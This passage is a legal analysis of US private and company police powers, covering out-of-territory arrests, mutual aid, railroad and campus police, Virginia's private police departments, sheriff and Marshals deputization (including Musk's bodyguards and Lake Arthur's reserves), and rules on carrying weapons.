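A suspect arrested outside the officer's territory will probably not succeed with a constitutional argument. Welty, in *Police Jurisdiction in Satellite and Related Areas*, describes such an arrest as a statutory problem rather than a constitutional one. He cites *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), in which police arrested a man for driving with a suspended license although state law did not authorize an arrest for that offense. The US Supreme Court held that the arrest did not violate the Fourth Amendment,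 which bars unreasonable searches and seizures.

The suspect can also ask a North Carolina court to exclude the evidence because of a "substantial" violation of the state's Criminal Procedure Act. The judge weighs the importance of the interest at stake, how far the officer departed from the law, whether the officer did so willfully, and whether excluding the evidence would deter future violations. Denning reports in *Seeking Suppression for Out-of-Jurisdiction Arrests* that the state's appellate courts have repeatedly found that such arrests were not substantial violations.

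One of her examples is *State v. Scruggs* (2011). According to the opinion on case.law, two officers from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro were assigned to a traffic checkpoint on another university's campus. Rain canceled the checkpoint, so they went looking for drunk drivers around the county. They stopped and arrested a driver, and the court ruled that prosecutors could use the evidence even if the officers had left their territory.

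*Scruggs* offers a private company only weak support, because the officers in that case worked for a public university and were acting under a mutual aid agreement. Company police who patrolled a highway with no agreement would have departed further from the law, and after the Newton Grove letters they would have difficulty claiming an honest mistake. However, their territorial limits are in the Company Police Act, so a suspect might first have to show that crossing those limits also violated the Criminal Procedure Act.

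Other states may be stricter. In *State v. Zilke*, a Georgia campus officer stopped a driver who was not on or near university property, and the trial court threw out the driver's breath test. An appeals court reversed that decision, but the state supreme court then reversed the appeals court.

Acting outside an officer's territory is riskier for the officer and his employer than for the prosecutor. In North Carolina, an officer who stops a driver or pedestrian outside his territory without being in pursuit can lose his commission and face a lawsuit or criminal charges. The Maryland Code's *Liability for wrongful actions or abuse of powers* (2013) makes a special police officer responsible for using his powers on property outside his jurisdiction, and makes the company that requested his appointment responsible for any wrongful act he commits in the course of his duties.

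### Mutual aid and temporary assistance

A company can extend its officers' territory if a public authority agrees. In North Carolina, only campus police could make mutual aid agreements until 2017. *Senate Bill 257*, a staff analysis for the legislature (Darden, 2017), dates the change to June 28 of that year. The Department of Justice's 2013 guide, which predates the change, gives the old rule.

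Any company police agency may now make an agreement with a town's governing board, or with a county if the sheriff consents. The act gives company police the same scope for these agreements as a city police department.

How this works for a private agency is less certain. Under the general mutual aid statute, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2023, the head of the agency that needs help requests it in writing. The visiting officers then have the powers and immunities of that agency's officers and follow its commanders' orders, while their own agency continues to pay them. But the statute's definitions include only certain company police forces, such as those at universities. A company should therefore write the rules on command, pay and liability into its agreement rather than rely on the general statute.

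Company police can also give temporary assistance without an agreement, but only if a police chief, a sheriff or a designee of either asks for it. The officers then have the same powers as the agency they are helping, but they do not become its officers, employees or agents. The legislature specified that this provision does not widen their authority to run their own investigations outside their territory. A patrol officer can still ask a company police officer for immediate help, as he could any private person.

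These changes probably would not have allowed Newton Grove's arrangement. Its police had resigned, so the town may have had no chief to request assistance. The sheriff could have asked for the company's officers, but the act allows only "temporary" help, which does not easily cover permanently replacing the town police. A formal agreement with the town board would have been more likely to work, although the general statute also describes temporary help between existing agencies.

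In Virginia, a county, city or town may make a mutual aid agreement with a company in its area that employs special conservators. In a county with no police department, the sheriff may do so. The statute does not require the circuit court to approve the agreement. A conservator working under one has the same authority he has on the property he normally protects, so if his court order gives him no power to arrest, he would not gain it through the agreement. In North Carolina, by contrast, an officer who gives temporary assistance gets the powers of the agency he is helping.

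## Railroad police, campus police and other forces with their own statutes

An ordinary company's officers can usually work beyond their employer's property only during a pursuit or with a public authority's agreement. Legislatures have given some other private officers broader authority. A railroad officer commissioned in one state can enforce the law in others, and North Carolina's campus police can act on the streets beside the campus. Virginia has validated nine private police departments whose qualified officers count as law-enforcement officers, a status that special conservators of the peace don't have.

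### How a railroad officer's commission crosses state lines

A railroad's property may run through a dozen states, and a gang can break into a freight car in one state and sell the contents in the next. According to Police Chief Magazine, railroad police needed legislation to use their existing authority across state lines. Congress passed it in 1990 as part of a general crime law.

The provision is now section 28101 of the U.S. Code's *Title 49*. It applies to an officer who works for a railroad, as an employee or a contractor, and who holds a state's certification or commission as a police officer. He may enforce the laws of any jurisdiction where the railroad owns property, but only to protect:

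- the railroad's employees, passengers and patrons;
- property, equipment and facilities that the railroad owns, leases, operates or maintains;
- goods in interstate or foreign commerce while the railroad has them;
- people, equipment and material that are moving by rail and are vital to national defense.

The procedure is in part 207 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 49*, which the Federal Railroad Administration, the federal rail safety regulator, first issued in 1994. For an officer who lives and works in North Carolina, and whose railroad also owns track in Virginia, it works like this:

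1. The railroad designates him as a railroad police officer, and North Carolina commissions him. The commission must come from the state where he lives or the state where he mainly works.
2. The railroad sends Virginia officials a notice by certified mail. It gives his name, his badge number or other identifier, the date and state of his commission, and the name of the railroad official who designated him. It also includes color photographs of the types of badges and identification cards that the railroad uses.
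3. His authority in Virginia begins when the state receives a notice that meets these requirements.

Part 207 does not make the authority of a railroad police officer commissioned in another state depend on Virginia's approval. The railroad's notice must give the date of his training in state law, apparently meaning the law of the state that commissioned him. He could therefore start work in Virginia without studying Virginia law, although a sensible railroad would teach it to him first.

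A railroad police officer commissioned in North Carolina has, while working in Virginia, the powers that Virginia law provides, whatever North Carolina would have allowed him. The statute, section 28101, gives him the authority of "a police officer" commissioned in the state he is visiting, but the regulation, part 207, gives him the authority of a *railroad* police officer commissioned there. If a state gives its railroad police less power than its city police, the regulation gives a visiting officer less power than the statute seems to, so a cautious railroad would follow the regulation.

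In the 1990 law, the phrase that limits officers to local powers came at the end of the fourth purpose, so a reader might have thought it applied only to national defense shipments. When Congress reorganized the title in 1994, the revisers moved the phrase ahead of all four purposes to reflect what they called "the probable intent of Congress".

### Off railroad property

Part 207 generally limits a visiting officer's powers to railroad property, which it defines broadly to include rights-of-way, easements, buildings, equipment and cargo. An officer may also leave the property to pursue someone he suspects of breaking the law on it.

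A railroad police officer can do other police work off the property, including investigations and arrests, if state law permits, as it does in some states. The North Carolina General Assembly exempted railroad police from the property limits on arrest that bind other company police. Michigan gives its railroad officers statewide authority, according to *Licensing Railroad Police Officers*, a page from the state's police standards commission (MCOLES). Railroad officers there must meet the same training and employment standards as other police in the state.

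A railroad officer working outside the state that commissioned him must still act for one of the protective purposes in federal law. If a North Carolina railroad officer sees a robbery at a diner across the road from the rail yard, state law apparently lets him arrest the robber. A colleague with only a Virginia commission could not rely on part 207 to make that arrest unless the robbery threatened the railroad's people, property or cargo.

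### Lending, moving and hiring railroad officers

Since 2007, a railroad has been able to lend officers temporarily to another railroad that asks for help. During the assignment, the officer counts as the second railroad's employee or agent and may enforce the law wherever that railroad owns property. A railroad with a run of thefts in one yard can borrow experienced officers instead of recruiting new ones.

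Congress loosened the rules again in 2015. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Police Officers* (2016) explains that the earlier law covered only a railroad's own employees, and that an officer who moved to another state needed a new commission immediately. Railroads may now use contractors as police officers. An officer who moves his home or main job to another state now has a year to apply for a commission there and keeps his powers in the meantime.

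The new state may choose to accept training from another state's recognized police academy or a federal training center if the officer is also commissioned by that other state. It can still require courses in its own law.

State law may not yet reflect the change on contractors. North Carolina's Company Police Act still defines railroad police as officers "employed by a certified rail carrier". A security contractor seeking railroad commissions for its staff there should ask the attorney general's office whether they qualify.

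Few railroads use the system. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that its rule would affect about 30 of them, because most small railroads could not afford police. The agency's *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) cites an industry count of 525 annual commissions. The agency expects railroads to send states 52 notices a year, each taking 15 minutes, and only eight officers a year to apply for a new commission after moving.

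By that estimate, a railroad needs about 15 minutes of paperwork to extend an officer's powers to another state. An ordinary company that wanted its North Carolina officers to work at a site in Virginia would have to register each officer and persuade a judge that the site needed them.

Section 28101 and part 207 appear to have stayed the same in 2025 and 2026. In an April 2026 notice, the agency proposed to extend the paperwork requirements without changing them, and in June 2026 eCFR's *Title 49* listed the same seven sections in part 207.

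The Combating Organized Retail Crime Act (CORCA) passed the House 348 to 60 in 2026. It would coordinate federal, state, local and railroad police in joint investigations of organized theft, according to Chirls in *Businesses urge Senate to act on cargo theft bill*. Railroads reported losing more than $200 million to cargo theft in 2025. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Vera Institute of Justice's *CORCA Looks Stalled in Congress amid Growing Surveillance Concerns* suggests it may not get much further.

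### Could other industries claim the same powers?

The argument for railroad police is that the same train, cargo and thieves may pass through several states in a day, so an officer whose powers ended at each border would be of little use. A company with a data center in each of six states, by contrast, needs officers at each site, and a guard in Virginia will rarely have a reason to arrest anyone in Ohio.

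The comparison is stronger for valuable equipment in transit. If a company ships servers by rail, railroad police can protect them as cargo while the railroad has them. But those officers work for the railroad, and the federal law does not let them escort the servers after the railroad has handed over the shipment.

Section 28101 covers only rail carriers, though trucking companies seem to have almost as good a claim to police powers. They also carry freight across state lines, and the businesses lobbying for the theft bill put the industry's losses at $18 million a day. Crossing state lines was evidently not enough by itself to win these powers. It probably helped that railroads already had police with state commissions, as they had in North Carolina since 1871, so Congress only had to extend the reach of existing forces.

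The one-year transfer period would be useful to any company that moves trained officers between states, but states train them very differently. If Congress extended the railroad rule to every company, North Carolina might have to accept Virginia officers who have had only a small fraction of the training it requires of its own. It already takes a similar risk with visiting railroad officers, but they are few and their federal powers serve narrow purposes.

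### Campus police and the streets around them

Universities want broader powers for a different reason. Public streets often run through a campus, and students cross them all day. If a campus officer's authority stopped at the curb, he could arrest a thief outside the library but not on the crosswalk in front of it, unless he was already chasing the thief.

North Carolina's Company Police Act gives campus police the usual powers on the college's property and on the part of any public road that passes through or immediately adjoins it. A campus officer could therefore arrest a protester who broke the law on the shoulder of such a road, where a company's officers would generally have no power.

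The additional territory is limited and does not include a student apartment two blocks from campus unless the college owns or controls the building. To cover the surrounding neighborhood, the college would need a mutual aid agreement, as a company would.

Two North Carolina statutes now govern campus forces. The state enacted a separate Campus Police Act, chapter 74G of its General Statutes, but agencies already licensed under the Company Police Act remained under that act. These agencies must belong to a campus of the University of North Carolina or to a private college that the state has licensed or exempted from licensing, so a technology company's corporate "campus" does not qualify.

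Some companies have a fair argument for similar treatment because of how their property is laid out. A large data center may have buildings on both sides of a public road, and its officers lose their powers each time they cross it. Extending the campus rule to such a road would be a modest change. But a data center needs the rule less than a university does, because a university's officers protect thousands of people who use the street, while a data center has few pedestrians and can usually wait for county deputies to handle trouble outside the fence.

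Research on campus police is of little use to a data center owner on this question. MacDonald, Klick and Grunwald's study of the University of Pennsylvania's force and Heaton and colleagues' study of the University of Chicago's both measure street crime. Patrols that deter muggers on a busy block may do nothing to stop a planned break-in at a guarded building, and neither study tested whether they do.

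### Virginia's nine private police departments

For decades, Virginia's Department of Criminal Justice Services recognized nine "private police departments". One belonged to Babcock & Wilcox, a maker of nuclear equipment. The others served the Carilion Clinic hospitals, the Kings Dominion theme park, Bridgewater Airpark and five resort or residential communities: Aquia Harbor, Kingsmill, Lake Monticello, Massanutten and Wintergreen.

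Officers in the nine departments got their arrest powers from circuit courts, as special conservators of the peace, but the law-enforcement community treated the departments much like public police agencies. A recognized law-enforcement agency could make mutual aid agreements with local police, help fund regional training academies and use the State Police's criminal information network. State law gave conservators none of these rights.

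In 2013 the attorney general's office issued an informal opinion that the department could not legally recognize the nine as law-enforcement agencies unless the legislature expressly authorized it. The later history comes from a formal opinion of September 2016, reproduced in Ezel's *Does Virginia's 2015 amendment giving private police departments 'law-enforcement officer' status*.

In 2014 a committee of the Virginia House of Delegates asked the state's secretary of public safety to convene a task force. The task force found that officers at the nine departments received training "practically identical" to that of public police, although the law required much less of conservators. The state's association of police chiefs wanted the departments to keep their status. The Virginia State Crime Commission reviewed the findings and endorsed a bill to preserve that status.

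A separate Virginia General Assembly bill, *Conservators of the peace, special; orders of appointment* (2015), would have gone much further. As introduced in January 2015, it would have let any city, county or town authorize private police departments by ordinance. These departments could have policed land that a private entity owned or leased, along with adjoining areas named in the ordinance. They would have needed state certification and liability insurance, and their officers would also have had to be special conservators of the peace.

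The legislature settled on a stricter rule in chapter 195 of its 2015 acts. No organization may operate a private police department, or claim to be one, unless a statute or an act of the legislature authorizes it. The chapter validated the nine departments that the state had recognized on January 1, 2013, on condition that their officers met all the requirements for public police, including minimum training. It also added private police officers to the state's definition of "law-enforcement officer".

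### Did the amendment actually grant any power?

Chapter 195 only changed definitions, while Virginia's other law-enforcement officers got their powers from separate statutes, one for each type of agency. David Toscano, a member of the House of Delegates, asked the attorney general whether changing the definitions was enough to grant police powers, and whether the legislature could give those powers to a private company's employees at all.

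Attorney General Mark Herring said that the state supreme court had long allowed the legislature to delegate specific law-enforcement authority to employees of private businesses. One precedent was a 1936 railroad case, *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Haun*.

The definition was harder to interpret. It covers a private department's employee "who is responsible for the prevention and detection of crime" and for enforcing the state's criminal, traffic or highway laws. Herring conceded that these words could merely describe officers who already had police powers from another source. But no other statute gave them those powers, so on that reading the definition would cover no one, and the nine police departments that the legislature had told to continue operating would have no officers with police powers. He concluded that the amendment did grant the powers to officers who met the state's requirements.

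Toscano also asked whether an act that both defined and empowered these officers broke the state constitution's rule that a law may have only one object. Herring thought it did not, because everything in the act concerned the powers of private police.

His reasoning is persuasive because the legislature clearly meant to save the nine departments. But an attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, and the legislature has amended the definition since 2016. It would have been safer for the legislature to grant the powers explicitly.

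Babcock & Wilcox shows that a sensitive industrial site in Virginia can have its own police, but it is a poor precedent for a newcomer. The legislature protected departments that had existed for years and already trained their officers to police standards, without deciding that nuclear plants, theme parks or any other kind of business should have police. A company that wants the same status today would need an act of the legislature.

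### The word "police" and the state seal

Ordinary special conservators lost some of the outward signs of status while the nine departments gained it. In 2014, the Code of Virginia's section on conservators let a judge allow one to wear the title "police" on his badge or uniform and to use the state seal on his credentials. The legislature amended that section in three acts in 2015 and has amended it several times since.

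The current Code of Virginia bans the word "police" from a conservator's uniform, badge, credentials and vehicle. Only conservators who work for a state agency may use the state seal. A judge can make exceptions for good cause for two employers, the Shenandoah Valley Regional Airport Commission and the Richmond Metropolitan Transportation Authority, if the conservator meets the full requirements for public police.

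| | 2014 text | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| The word "police" | Judge could allow it on a badge or uniform | Banned, with exceptions for two named employers |
| State seal | Judge could allow it on a badge or other credential | State agency employees only, with the same two exceptions |
| Powers | Judge could grant all the powers of any other conservator of the peace | Only duties for which the conservator's training qualifies him |
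| Registration | Some private corporations' officers exempt if they met police qualifications | Required for everyone |
| Financial protection | Bond of at least $10,000, or insurance | Insurance or self-insurance |
| Vehicle lights | Judge could limit lights and sirens on personal vehicles | Blue flashing lights banned; judge may allow other flashing lights and sirens |

The 2014 bond probably explains the $10,000 figure that survives in the Department of Criminal Justice Services' FAQ.

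These changes did not remove the power to make arrests, so a company guard in Virginia may have authority to arrest a trespasser while wearing nothing that identifies him as police. He should be ready to explain his authority quickly, and the company would be sensible to have him carry a copy of the court order.

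## Deputization of private staff by sheriffs and federal marshals

A sheriff, usually the elected head of a county's law enforcement, can appoint deputies who exercise the powers of the office. In some states these deputies can be private employees, so a company may be able to ask the sheriff to deputize its guards instead of applying to a judge, a governor or an attorney general. The company then depends on one official, who can often withdraw the powers at will.

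The US Marshals Service, the federal agency that protects the federal courts and tracks down fugitives, can also deputize outsiders. Its rules are much more restrictive about deputizing a private company's guards.

### Three ways to get a deputy at the gate

A deputy at a data center's gate may be there under one of three arrangements, and a visitor could not easily tell which:

- A deputized employee works for the company, which pays him and gives him his daily orders. The sheriff has separately granted him a deputy's powers.
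- An off-duty deputy works for the sheriff and takes extra shifts with the company. His powers come from his public job, so he keeps them if the company stops hiring him.
- An on-duty deputy at a funded post works for the sheriff, who assigns him to the site and commands him there. The company pays the sheriff's office for the service.

Only the deputized employee is a privately employed officer. An example is the guard in *Griffin v. Maryland*, a 1964 US Supreme Court case about arrests at an amusement park. He worked for a detective agency that protected the park, and the sheriff had deputized him at the park's request.

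Texas recently made it easier for landowners in its largest county to fund law enforcement posts. Since December 2025, the Texas *Local Government Code* has let a sheriff in a county of more than 3.3 million people contract with "an owner of land" to provide law enforcement on that land. Only Harris County, which includes most of Houston, is that large. The sheriff sets the terms, and the commissioners court, the county's governing board, cannot block the contract. A data center in a smaller county would need another legal basis for such a contract.

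For a company in Houston, contracting for sheriff's deputies may be more useful than having its own guards deputized. The deputies would already be trained, and their powers would not end at the property line because the law covers services "in and near" the owner's land. But they would answer to the sheriff, who could presumably call them away in an emergency unless the contract prevented it.

### Texas: regular and reserve deputies

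A Texas sheriff appoints a regular deputy in writing, and the deputy takes the official oath. The county clerk's office records the appointment and the oath and displays a list of all the sheriff's appointments. The deputy can then perform the sheriff's duties, including making arrests, and the statute on deputies does not confine him to a particular property.

The sheriff can dismiss the deputy at any time, unless a county civil service system protects him. The section sets no training standard, but Texas licenses peace officers under a separate law, chapter 1701 of the Occupations Code. A company should therefore check which license its candidate needs.

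The section does not mention deputies on a private payroll. A sheriff would have good reason to hesitate before appointing one, because he is responsible for a deputy's official acts and this deputy would take daily orders from a company. The sheriff may require the deputy to post a bond, which the sheriff can claim against if the deputy's conduct costs him money.

A reserve deputy is a more realistic choice for a company guard. The commissioners court must first authorize the sheriff to appoint reserves, and it may limit their number. Each reserve takes an oath and must also file a $2,000 bond unless the sheriff buys one bond for all of them or the county insures itself. The sheriff calls reserves into service when he thinks he needs more officers, and they have the same powers as other peace officers while they carry out the duties he assigns.

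A reserve's powers at other times depend on whether he meets the state's definition of a peace officer. If he does not, he may act as one only while performing official duties, so he would have no special powers during an ordinary shift for the company. If he does, the sheriff may authorize him to carry a weapon and act as a peace officer at all times.

A Texas company could therefore look for guards who already qualify as peace officers and ask the sheriff to appoint them as reserves with authority at all times. Reserve deputies are not exempt from the Private Security Act, so the guards would probably need security licenses as well. The company could then pay them as guards, and an arrest at the data center would seem lawful. But the law does not directly address this case, and a court might have to decide whether an arrest on a company shift was one of the "official acts" for which the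 sheriff is responsible.

### Tennessee: special deputies and private special deputies

Tennessee sheriffs can appoint special deputies "on urgent occasions, or when required for particular purposes". The sheriff decides whether the occasion is urgent, according to *Special Deputies Appointed Under T.C.A. § 8-8-212*, a guide from CTAS, the University of Tennessee's advisory service for counties. The guide cites court decisions on this point from as early as 1857.

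A special deputy must meet the same minimum qualifications as a full-time deputy and take the same oath as the sheriff. He must complete 80 hours of training in his first calendar year and 40 hours each year after that. He also needs a bond of at least $50,000 or the same amount of coverage under his employer's liability insurance. A sheriff who knowingly appoints an unqualified person commits a misdemeanor and can be fined up to $1,000.

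It is unclear whether a company could pay its own guards to serve as special deputies, because CTAS describes special deputies as volunteers who receive no pay or benefits except honoraria. They can perform only the "specific police functions" assigned to them, which need not include everything a regular deputy can do.

But other Tennessee provisions make sense only if some special deputies have private employers. Special deputies can meet the insurance rule with an employer's policy, and the liability rule directs injured people to sue the deputy or his employer. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter 274* also added special deputies to the exemptions from the private security licensing law, which would matter mainly to deputies who do guard work. So a guard might be able to earn a company wage for security work while serving the sheriff without pay. A company should get a legal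 opinion before relying on this, because Tennessee has a separate, very narrow category for deputies paid by a private employer.

Private special deputies are the officers in that category. Under the Tennessee Code's *Employment of private special deputies for security and law enforcement* (2019), only two kinds of employer could have them:

- the owner or management company of a resort area;
- a contractor guarding an air force base with "the most advanced and largest complex of flight simulation test facilities in the world", a description that apparently refers to Arnold Air Force Base.

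The employer hires the officer, then asks the county sheriff to appoint him. The sheriff must appoint a candidate who meets the qualifications for a police officer, has equivalent training and has the $50,000 bond or insurance. This removes most of the discretion sheriffs have over other deputies. The section does not specify how a sheriff could later remove a private special deputy.

Once appointed, the officer works independently of other law enforcement agencies and has the police powers needed to enforce all state laws. At a resort, he can also enforce the resort's own rules, whereas North Carolina's company police should not use their powers to enforce such rules. His territory includes all property the resort owns, leases or operates, along with public roads that adjoin it, run through it or connect its parts. A data center that wanted the same territory would first have to persuade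 the legislature to add data centers to the list.

Tennessee recently tightened the training rules for these officers. FastDemocracy's *SB 790* (2025) summarizes an act under which the state's police standards commission must certify private special deputies appointed from January 2026, if they qualify as police officers and complete an approved recruit course. They must attend training every year to stay certified. Previously, a sheriff had to judge whether a candidate's training, "from whatever source", was good enough.

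### Who answers for a deputy's mistakes

Tennessee protects its sheriffs from liability much better than Texas does. Under the Tennessee Code's *Liability for wrongs of deputies* (2026), a sheriff is not personally liable for wrongs committed by any deputy he appoints. The Code's *Waiver of governmental immunity* (2019) makes both the sheriff and the county immune for special deputies whom the county does not employ. Anyone injured by a company's deputy must sue the deputy, the company or both, "whether the special deputy is acting within the scope of employment or not". This wording may remove an employer's usual defense that its employee was acting outside his job.

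The immunity does not apply when volunteer or reserve deputies perform official duties under the sheriff's supervision or direction. A sheriff who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has some reason not to supervise a company's special deputies, which is a poor incentive if the public expects him to do so.

A county can keep its immunity even when it asks private special deputies for help. If a sheriff sends a resort's deputy to a crime outside the resort under a mutual assistance agreement, the county is still immune from liability for what the deputy does there. The resort may face a lawsuit over police work it did not order.

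In South Carolina, guards have a deputy's arrest power through their state license or registration, so a company does not need the sheriff to appoint them.

| Officer | Arrest power | Can a private employer pay him? | Who is liable for his wrongful acts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas regular deputy | Same as the sheriff's | Not addressed | The sheriff is responsible for official acts |
| Texas reserve deputy | Full while on duty for the sheriff; at other times only if he qualifies as a peace officer and the sheriff allows it | Apparently, for licensed guard work | Probably the sheriff, for official acts |
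| Tennessee special deputy | Depends on the functions assigned | Unclear | The deputy or his employer, if the county does not employ him; the county may be if the sheriff supervises him |
| Tennessee private special deputy | Full, on the employer's property and nearby roads | Yes, but only a resort or one air base contractor | The deputy or his employer |
| South Carolina licensed guard | A deputy's, on the property where he works | Yes | The sheriff does not appoint him |

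A sheriff who deputizes a company's guard takes on more risk in Texas than in Tennessee, where the company bears most of it. Texas sheriffs are therefore more likely to want a bond, insurance or a say in how the guard works.

### Who can become a special deputy marshal

The Marshals Service calls its own process special deputation. Section 0.112 of title 28 of the federal regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special deputation* (2014), lets the service's director give four groups of people the functions of a deputy US marshal:

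- selected officers or employees of the Justice Department;
- selected federal, state or local law enforcement officers, when the service needs them;
- selected employees of private security companies who protect federal courtrooms;
- other people whom the associate attorney general, a senior Justice Department official, designates.

The director chooses the federal court districts where the deputation applies. Each guard's deputation must show an expiry date.

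A data center's guards could qualify only through the last group, and an old legal opinion makes that difficult. The Justice Department's *Special Deputations of Private Citizens Providing Security to a Former Cabinet Member* considered whether the Marshals Service could deputize private guards hired by a former cabinet member. The Marshals Service had doubts about its authority to do so and knew of no other case in which anyone had used this power to commission private citizens as bodyguards for another private citizen.

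The lawyers concluded that the Marshals Service could not deputize the guards because the regulation at that time covered only government officers and employees. The attorney general could still deputize private citizens, but only to further a federal law enforcement function within the service's authority. The Justice Department left it to the service to decide first, on the facts of each case, whether such a function existed.

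Protecting a company's servers from burglars would be hard to fit into this rule, because burglary is ordinarily a state crime. The company would have a better argument if its guards were protecting a federal official or helping with a specific federal case.

### Elon Musk's bodyguards

In February 2025, the Marshals Service deputized private bodyguards who worked for Elon Musk, then in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office set up to cut federal spending. According to CNN (2025), Musk had no Secret Service detail, and his guards were limited in what they could do in Washington. CBS News reported that people close to him had become more worried about his safety after several death threats (*Elon Musk's private security detail deputized by U.S. Marshals Service, sources say*).

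The request came from the White House, according to internal emails in the U.S. Marshals Service's *Fourth Interim Response to Freedom of Information Act Request No. 2025-USMS-000897* (2026). The service released the emails after Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, sued for the records.

On February 6, Richard Kelly, the service's associate director for operations, wrote to the Office of the Deputy Attorney General about deputizing the guards. The next day he sent the acting deputy attorney general a memo recommending two-year deputations. By February 10, the office had approved the request, and a marshal in Texas was preparing to swear in some of the guards in Austin over the next two days. The email reporting the approval does not name the official who gave it.

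Kelly's memo described the deputation as "Valid only in furtherance of providing personal protection" for the head of DOGE. It would give the guards federal law enforcement authority, and Kelly expected them to carry firearms while protecting Musk. Hoodline's *Marshals Waived Training Rules to Deputize Musk’s Bodyguards* (2026), relaying a report in The Independent, states that the guards did not have general arrest powers, so they would have had no general power to arrest a burglar at a Tesla factory, for example.

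At least some of the guards did not meet the service's usual standards. For the guards he listed, Kelly waived the requirements that they have basic law enforcement training and a year's experience with an agency that has general arrest authority. A colleague drafted the wording on February 10, but Kelly's email authorizing the waivers is dated February 13, after the days planned for the oaths in Austin.

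The service still wanted proof that the guards had been trained to protect people. An official asked for their certificates on February 10 and asked again on February 21, "considering the recent news". The certificates arrived that afternoon, a day after CNN called the service about the deputations.

The approval did not closely follow the regulation either. Musk's guards were not government employees or courtroom guards, so they seem to fit only the group that the associate attorney general designates. The U.S. Marshals Service instead went to the office of the deputy attorney general, who ranks higher, probably because an earlier directive cited in Kelly's memo kept certain categories of deputation under the deputy attorney general's control.

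The old legal opinion does not clearly rule out deputizing Musk's private guards, because he was a government employee at the time and the former cabinet member was not. The government could argue that protecting a serving official from threats was a federal function, but that argument would be weaker when he was on private business.

Senate staff asked the Marshals Service what precedent it had for deputizing private security officers, and who would be liable if something went wrong. They also quoted CNN's report that the service had earlier deputized guards for Anthony Fauci, the government's infectious disease expert. Those guards worked for the health department's inspector general, so they were already federal employees. The service withheld its draft answers when it released the emails.

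Hoodline reported in April 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone had formally revoked the deputations after DOGE closed in November 2025. A two-year term from the date of issue would end in February 2027, but under the memo's wording, the guards could no longer use the authority once Musk stopped running DOGE.

A 2024 report by the Justice Department's inspector general warned that the U.S. Marshals Service's special deputation policies could let unqualified people be deputized, according to Hoodline.

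### The Lake Arthur reserve police

Federal officials had to approve the deputation of Musk's guards, but in Lake Arthur, a New Mexico village of about 430 people, the police chief gave police credentials to wealthy outsiders with little apparent supervision.

Lake Arthur, New Mexico, could not afford many police officers, so in 2005 the village accepted a proposal from its police chief, William Norwood, to recruit unpaid reserves. In *Playing Cop*, an investigation for the television station KRQE, Barker (2018) found at least 112 names on the reserve roster. More than 80 percent of those listed lived outside New Mexico. Members paid $400 a year to a private association connected with the force. They included former soldiers, martial arts champions and an Albuquerque businessman who kept a Lake Arthur patrol car at his home, 242 miles from the village.

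The best-known member was Robert Mercer, a New York hedge fund manager and political donor, who was a reserve officer from 2011 to 2017. The subtitle of *Robert Mercer Is The Richest Gun In The West* (Mider, 2018), a Bloomberg Businessweek article, described his aim as getting "an item that’s impossible to buy". A 2004 federal law for police officers lets holders of the credentials carry concealed weapons in every state and overrides many local restrictions.

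Bloomberg reported in *Koch Bodyguards Got Police Badges From Same Tiny Town as Mercer* that Koch Industries' security department had also used the program, obtaining badges for dozens of people over several years. Some worked directly for the company and others for an outside contractor.

The badges were much less useful for making arrests. Barker describes the commission cards as giving full police powers across the state, but also explains that New Mexico does not let uncertified reserves make arrests or act on their own. State law should prevail, since a village police chief cannot exempt the people he commissions from it.

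Some members used their status anyway. In 2015, a reserve who was not a certified officer joined a drug raid in a nearby town and was one of three people who fired their weapons. The suspect died, and prosecutors did not charge the reserve.

The program ended soon after the Businessweek article appeared in March 2018. Mayor Ysidro Salazar closed the reserve unit, recalled the credentials and put Norwood on leave. Norwood then resigned. The village asked the county sheriff to patrol instead, and state and federal officials investigated. By then the department had issued more than 300 badges, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Tycoon Robert Mercer’s Sheriff’s Badge Has Been Revoked*.

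In April 2018, a lawyer for the sheriff of Yuma County, Colorado, confirmed that Mercer had joined the sheriff's volunteer posse. This gave him another badge and again allowed him to carry a concealed weapon nationwide. Two years earlier, Mercer's foundation had given the county a $64,000 truck and $20,000 worth of Tasers, according to Colorado Politics' *Financier Robert Mercer gets a badge; Colo. sheriff gets a $64,000 truck* (2018). He lost the Colorado badge within about a year.

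## Weapons and the use of force

Robert Mercer's Lake Arthur badge was more useful for carrying a gun than for making arrests. By contrast, a company's officers can usually arrest people on the property they protect but often cannot take a gun far beyond it, and federal law generally bars them from having new machine guns. An officer who may carry a gun still needs a separate legal reason to fire it, which must be a danger to people.

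### Carrying a gun on duty

The North Carolina General Assembly let the company's own police supervisor decide whether its officers may carry concealed weapons, without approval from a judge or state official. The supervisor will normally be a trained officer, but works for the same company as the people he is arming.

The Code of Virginia instead lets the judge "limit or prohibit" weapons while a conservator is working, so the judge could grant full arrest powers but no gun, or allow a pistol but not a shotgun. The copy of the order that goes to local police must specify any firearm authority or limitation, so they can check whether an armed conservator is allowed to carry his weapon.

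A Virginia conservator may also hold a separate registration as an armed security officer. The statute preserves that registration's rights and restrictions, but it doesn't address cases where the judge has banned the conservator from carrying a gun. A company should assume that the judge's ban prevails, because it applies whenever he is working as a conservator.

The District of Columbia has both armed and unarmed special police officers. The *Restrictions* rule in the D.C. Municipal Regulations, as of December 2024, bars them from displaying a weapon or badge away from the property or area named in their commissions. Armed officers must leave their guns at the site when they go off duty, unless the site has no adequate storage and the police chief certifies this and notes it on the commission.

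An officer whose commission covers several sites may carry his gun between those sites and his home, but only immediately before and after work and "without deviation". Stopping at a supermarket on the way home would break the rule. He must also carry a copy of his commission whenever he is on duty, in uniform or armed. The rule preserves his authority during fresh pursuit, so he can presumably stay armed when he pursues someone beyond the property.

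A data center owner with one site in the District would therefore need a secure place to store guns there, and would be wise to record who takes each one out.

### Carrying a gun in other states

The Lake Arthur officers' nationwide carry privileges come from the federal Law Enforcement Officers Safety Act of 2004. Its section on serving officers, 18 U.S.C. 926B, covers only "an employee of a governmental agency". A company police officer does not qualify, even with a state commission and full arrest powers, because his employer is a company.

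The section's other requirements also depend on a public employer. The agency must authorize the officer to carry a gun, set the shooting standards he meets and issue his photographic identification. Other states have to accept an armed officer they did not screen, so Congress probably wanted a public agency to vouch for him.

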